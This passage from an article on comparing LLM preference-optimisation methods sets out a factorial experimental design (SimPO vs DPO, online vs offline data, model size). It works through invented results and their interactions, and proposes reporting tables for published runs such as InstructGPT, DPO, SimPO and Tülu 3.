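| Which method is best? | Starting checkpoint, prompts, source of labels, tuning budget, scoring | The whole method, including the extras its developers recommend | Every setting of each method |
| Which recipe gives the best model? | Total budget, scoring | Anything | Anything the budget allows |

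### A design with eight cells

Suppose a team wants to know whether SimPO beats DPO, and whether the answer depends on fresh data or model size. The study by Gorbatovski and colleagues is close to a template, because every loss in their main comparison started from the same SFT checkpoint and had its own hyperparameter search. They left out online data to isolate the effect of the loss. The team would add it back and compare two losses on two kinds of data, offline and online, at two model sizes, say 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. That makes eight combinations, or cells, and a study that runs all of them has a factorial design.

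1. The team trains one SFT model at each size on the same examples. Every run at that size starts from it, and DPO also uses it as the reference model.
2. It picks 10,000 training prompts, a separate set for choosing settings and another for the final test.
3. For the offline runs, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt before training. For the online runs, the current policy writes them. One reward model labels all the pairs, and every run makes a single pass, so each trains on 10,000 labelled pairs.
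4. The team tries 12 settings in each cell and keeps the one that does best on the prompts for choosing settings.
5. It trains that setting again with five new seeds and scores these runs on the test prompts. The judge comes from a different model family than the reward model.

The search takes 8 × 12 = 96 runs and the final stage takes 8 × 5 = 40. With the two SFT runs, the total is 138.

Each final seed needs its own set of offline pairs. If all five offline runs trained on the same pairs, their scores would vary only with factors such as data order, while the online scores would also vary with the answers sampled from the policy. Offline training would then look more stable than it is. All five seeds still start from the same SFT model at each size, so the results may not hold for another starting checkpoint.

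Each cell in the eight-cell design gets 12 settings, the same number that Meng and colleagues gave DPO if they tried every combination of their four learning rates and three values of β. On the same assumption, SimPO got 48, from four learning rates, two values of β and six margins. If all settings were equally good and runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 48 would on average beat the best of 12 by 1.2 points. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate across their four main set-ups, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the larger search also gave SimPO more chances to find a setting that was actually better. The eight-cell design therefore draws SimPO's 12 settings at random from the same ranges.

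### Reading off the effects

Here are invented results, each averaged over five seeds. The scores are win rates against the starting checkpoint of the same size, so they measure improvement rather than absolute quality.

| Size | Data | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | Offline | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 1.5 billion | Online | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| 7 billion | Offline | 62% | 66% | +4 |
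| 7 billion | Online | 70% | 68% | −2 |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over all combinations of the other factors. The main effect of the loss is the average of the last column, which is 1 point in SimPO's favour. Online data adds 4, 2, 8 and 2 points in the four possible comparisons, so its main effect is +4. The main effect of size is also +4.

The interaction between loss and data is the change in SimPO's average lead from offline to online training. SimPO leads by 3 points offline, with fixed pairs, and trails by 1 point online, with fresh pairs, so the interaction is −4 points. The lead drops by 2 points for the small model and 6 for the large one, and the difference between those drops is the three-way interaction between loss, data and model size.

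If runs within a cell vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, each main effect compares 20 runs with 20 others and has a standard error of 0.63. The 95% intervals, which ignore uncertainty from the choice of prompts, are then:

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO instead of DPO | +1 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| Online instead of offline | +4 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Change in SimPO's lead with online data | −4 | −6.6 to −1.4 |
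| Difference in that change between sizes | −4 | −9.2 to 1.2 |

The team could report that SimPO's advantage depends on the data, but not that this dependence grows with model size. The change in SimPO's lead is an interaction, and its standard error is twice that of a main effect, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many runs.

Many papers change one thing at a time instead. With the same 40 final runs, a team could train the small offline DPO model ten times as it is and ten times with each of the three changes. They would estimate each effect by comparing only ten runs with ten others, which would raise its standard error to 0.89. SimPO, online data and the larger model would each look like an improvement, so a developer would adopt all three and get 68%. DPO with online data and the larger model gets 70%, but the team would never have trained that combination.

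A published case has the same structure. Meng and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on them twice, first with labels from PairRM and later with labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 11.2 |
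| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 1.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 9.0 |

Better labels helped IPO a great deal, bringing it nearly level with DPO. They hardly helped KTO, which went from 7 points behind DPO to 14. The size of these shifts is uncertain because the paper reports no repeated runs, and because SimPO's β and margin changed along with the labels. Still, a table with only one labeller would have misled readers about how far apart the methods are.

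### Where to save money

The search uses most of the compute, so it is the place to start cutting. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings ranked similarly after 30% of training and at the end. If the 96 search runs stop at that point, the study uses about as much compute as 69 full runs instead of 136, although a team should first check that early rankings hold for its other methods. Trying six settings per cell instead of 12 saves another 48 search runs. Cutting the seeds from five to three is less worthwhile, because it saves only 16 runs and raises the standard error of each main effect from 0.63 to 0.82.

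If that still takes too much compute, the team should drop a whole factor. The obvious choice is model size, keeping only the size that the paper's claims are about. That leaves all four combinations of loss and data, with 68 runs before any shortening.

Dropping individual cells does more damage, though it seems to save as much compute. Suppose the team runs only offline SimPO and online DPO at the small size, and offline DPO and online SimPO at the large size. Each level of every factor still appears twice, but interactions get mixed into the main effects. In the invented example, SimPO's estimated lead becomes 2 points instead of 1, and the estimated effect of size becomes 2 points instead of 4. Li's comparison of model size and LoRA has one empty cell, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

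### What no design can hold fixed

Unlike an offline method, an online method needs labels for its new answers. The best match is to have one reward model label both sets of pairs, as in the eight-cell design. If the offline data already have human labels, the team can train the reward model on those pairs alone, as Tang and colleagues did with their preference model, and then compare its labels with people's on a sample of the online pairs. The paper should include a sentence such as "The online runs used no new human labels, and on 200 of their pairs the reward model's labels matched people's 71% of the time."

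SimPO has no reference model to match with DPO's. The nearest substitute is to start both methods from the same checkpoint and report each policy's KL from it, measured on the policy's own answers. Meng and colleagues instead measured KL on the winning answers in a held-out set, which shows how the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers changed, but not how far its own answers have drifted. The sentence to add is "SimPO has no reference model, so the table gives each policy's KL from the shared starting checkpoint."

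To separate the effect of removing the reference model from the effects of SimPO's length division and margin, the team also needs runs without each of those two additions. It needs these runs from every starting checkpoint in the study, because the margin's effect can vary by checkpoint. Meng and colleagues found that the margin added 4.7 points on a Mistral model they had put through SFT themselves, but only 1.2 points on Mistral's own instruct model.

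Sometimes a team can't start from the model that generated the preference data because it doesn't have that model. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with a public set of 170,000 dialogues generated by an unknown model. They first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference, which brought the reference closer to the data. In a comparison, every method should start from the same fine-tuned model, including methods that need no reference.

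A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good, while separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings don't show which is better if both answers get the same rating. Neither kind of label can replace the other, so the fairest comparison collects both from the same people on the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a similar process for InstructGPT, in which labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. With such data, DPO could train on the rankings and KTO on a yes-or-no verdict. The study should measure labelling time in minutes, because ranking answers and giving a thumbs up or down take different amounts of effort.

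A team with only existing pairs has to split them to train KTO, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did. It should then add the sentence "KTO's labels come from split pairs, so this test does not show how it performs on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback."

### The table, filled in

A reporting table needs entries for design, data, training resources, tuning and evaluation. The two tables below give these for five runs. "Unstated" marks details missing from a paper's account of the experiment. The KTO row describes a rerun in the SimPO paper, chosen because it shares SimPO's starting checkpoint and pairs. The rerun used the Adam optimiser and the original experiments used RMSProp, so it is not an exact copy of the original method. SGRPO is one of three GRPO variants in Li's study.

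| Run | Starting checkpoint and reference | Objective | Answers and judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters (Ouyang and colleagues) | GPT-3 after SFT, also the reference | PPO with a 6-billion-parameter reward model; KL in the reward, β = 0.02; a pretraining term | Human rankings of 4–9 answers for 33,000 prompts; new answers to 31,000 prompts |
| DPO on Reddit summaries (Rafailov and colleagues) | GPT-J after SFT, also the reference | DPO, β = 0.5 | Human comparisons of summaries from a different SFT model |
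| SimPO on Llama 3 8B (Meng and colleagues) | Llama 3 after SFT on UltraChat; no reference | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | UltraFeedback pairs |
| KTO on Llama 3 8B, rerun (Meng and colleagues) | The same SFT model, also the reference | KTO with equal weights; chosen β unstated | Good and bad answers from the same pairs |
| SGRPO on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (Li) | Qwen's instruct model; no KL penalty | GRPO variant, four answers per prompt | New answers to GSM8K problems; reward rule unstated in the set-up section |

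| Run | Training cost | Settings tried | Runs behind the score | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 60 petaflop/s-days | Two learning rates at this size; β and the pretraining weight in separate sweeps | Unstated | Labellers preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time |
| DPO | Unstated | β not meaningfully tuned | Unstated | GPT-4 preferred it to human-written summaries 61% of the time |
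| SimPO | Eight H100s; hours only in a chart | 48, if fully crossed | Unstated | GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline, 805 prompts: 22.0% length-controlled, 20.3% raw |
| KTO, rerun | Eight H100s; hours unstated | 12, if fully crossed | Unstated | Same test: 14.2% length-controlled, 12.4% raw |
| SGRPO | Two H100s; about 235 GPU-hours for the study's 240 runs | One | 3 | 1,319 GSM8K problems, strict format: 58.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |

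A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a million billion operations per second. The scores come from four different tests, so only SimPO and KTO can be compared directly.

Only the SGRPO row gives the number of runs behind its score. The SimPO paper prints a standard deviation beside each win rate, 1.2 points in SimPO's case. This almost certainly reflects the choice of prompts, because sampling 805 prompts at random would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points at a win rate of 20%. A column heading such as "runs behind the score" would keep readers from mistaking it for variation between training runs.

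Some of the people who judged the final InstructGPT models had also labelled the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of judges who had produced none of it. The two groups had similar preferences. This check is worth copying, and it would also suit studies in which an AI model both labels the training data and judges the results.

Published tables also contain errors that readers could catch if they had the raw results. The SimPO paper's main table and appendix list the same three pairs of AlpacaEval scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO on Llama 3 8B, but assign them to different methods. For example, a score of 12.3% is attributed to SLiC-HF in one table and to CPO in the other. The error doesn't affect SimPO or DPO, but anyone who copies the scores for these three baselines has to guess which table is right.

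### Standards that already exist

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) called for fuller reporting of language-processing experiments, and Casper and colleagues argued for disclosure about RLHF in 2023. Several papers on preference optimisation already meet part of the standard.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, tabulates the base model, training data and benchmarks for each paper it covers, along with technical details such as the reward signal, clipping, length normalisation and KL penalty. These cover most of the design and data columns. The survey's description of its tables doesn't mention tuning budgets, seeds or compute used, which a survey can report only if the original papers do.

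The original DPO paper handled penalty strength well in its smallest experiment. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They ran several algorithms at different penalty strengths, 22 runs in all, and measured reward and KL after every 100 updates. When they plotted reward against KL, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Their larger experiments have no such curves, and later papers mostly copied the single win rate those experiments reported.

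Tülu 3 comes closest to full disclosure. Lambert and colleagues released the model after every training stage, along with the data, training code and evaluation code. They also split their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not examine while developing the models. Readers can therefore check how far the recipe overfits the development benchmarks for every skill except safety, which the unseen set does not cover.

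Li released the configuration files and the raw evaluation outputs, and designed the code so that adding a new algorithm requires only a new loss function. Shared code removes many accidental differences between methods, but it can also spread a mistake to all of them, as happened with the seed error in that study.

### Cost, and the case for recipes

Most of the table takes almost no extra work to report, because a team knows its starting checkpoint, labeller, number of settings and number of runs by the time it writes the paper. A single run is acceptable if the table lists the number of runs as 1. Ouyang and colleagues tried only two learning rates for their largest model and gave limited computing as the reason, which is all readers need to know.

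The objection is much stronger against repeated runs of large models. InstructGPT's main training run used 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Four more seeds would have used another 240 petaflop/s-days, or nearly 7% of pretraining, to put an error bar on one score. Few companies would pay for that. A reasonable compromise is to run the factorial design on smaller models and report a single large run as a single run. Since rankings can change with size, the small study can't prove which method is best for the large model, but it shows how much scores vary and which factors interact.

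Companies may also want to keep their data secret. They can still disclose the number of judgements, whether people or models made them, and how many settings they tried for each method, none of which reveals the data.

The other objection is that developers need to know which recipe is best, not why it works. This is right for a developer whose model, labels and budget match those in the paper, and a fair test of complete recipes is then more useful than any factorial study. The cost columns matter even more in such a test, because a recipe that wins by one point at ten times the price is the wrong choice for many buyers.

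But few developers copy a recipe exactly. They have a different base model or can't use the same labeller, so they need to know which parts of the recipe still work. In the results with PairRM and ArmoRM labels, switching to the better labeller would have gained a team 11 points with IPO and one point with KTO. A table of finished recipes would not have shown this difference.

Scores after each stage give some of this information without any extra training. For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Lambert and colleagues report these:

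| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 30.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 59.9% |
| RLVR | 51.4% | 67.3% |

DPO produced nearly all of the gain in chat but made the model worse at maths. RLVR then raised the maths score above its level before DPO. The scores come from one sequence of stages, so they don't show what RLVR would have done without DPO before it. A developer who needs only a maths model can still tell from them that DPO is the first stage to try leaving out.
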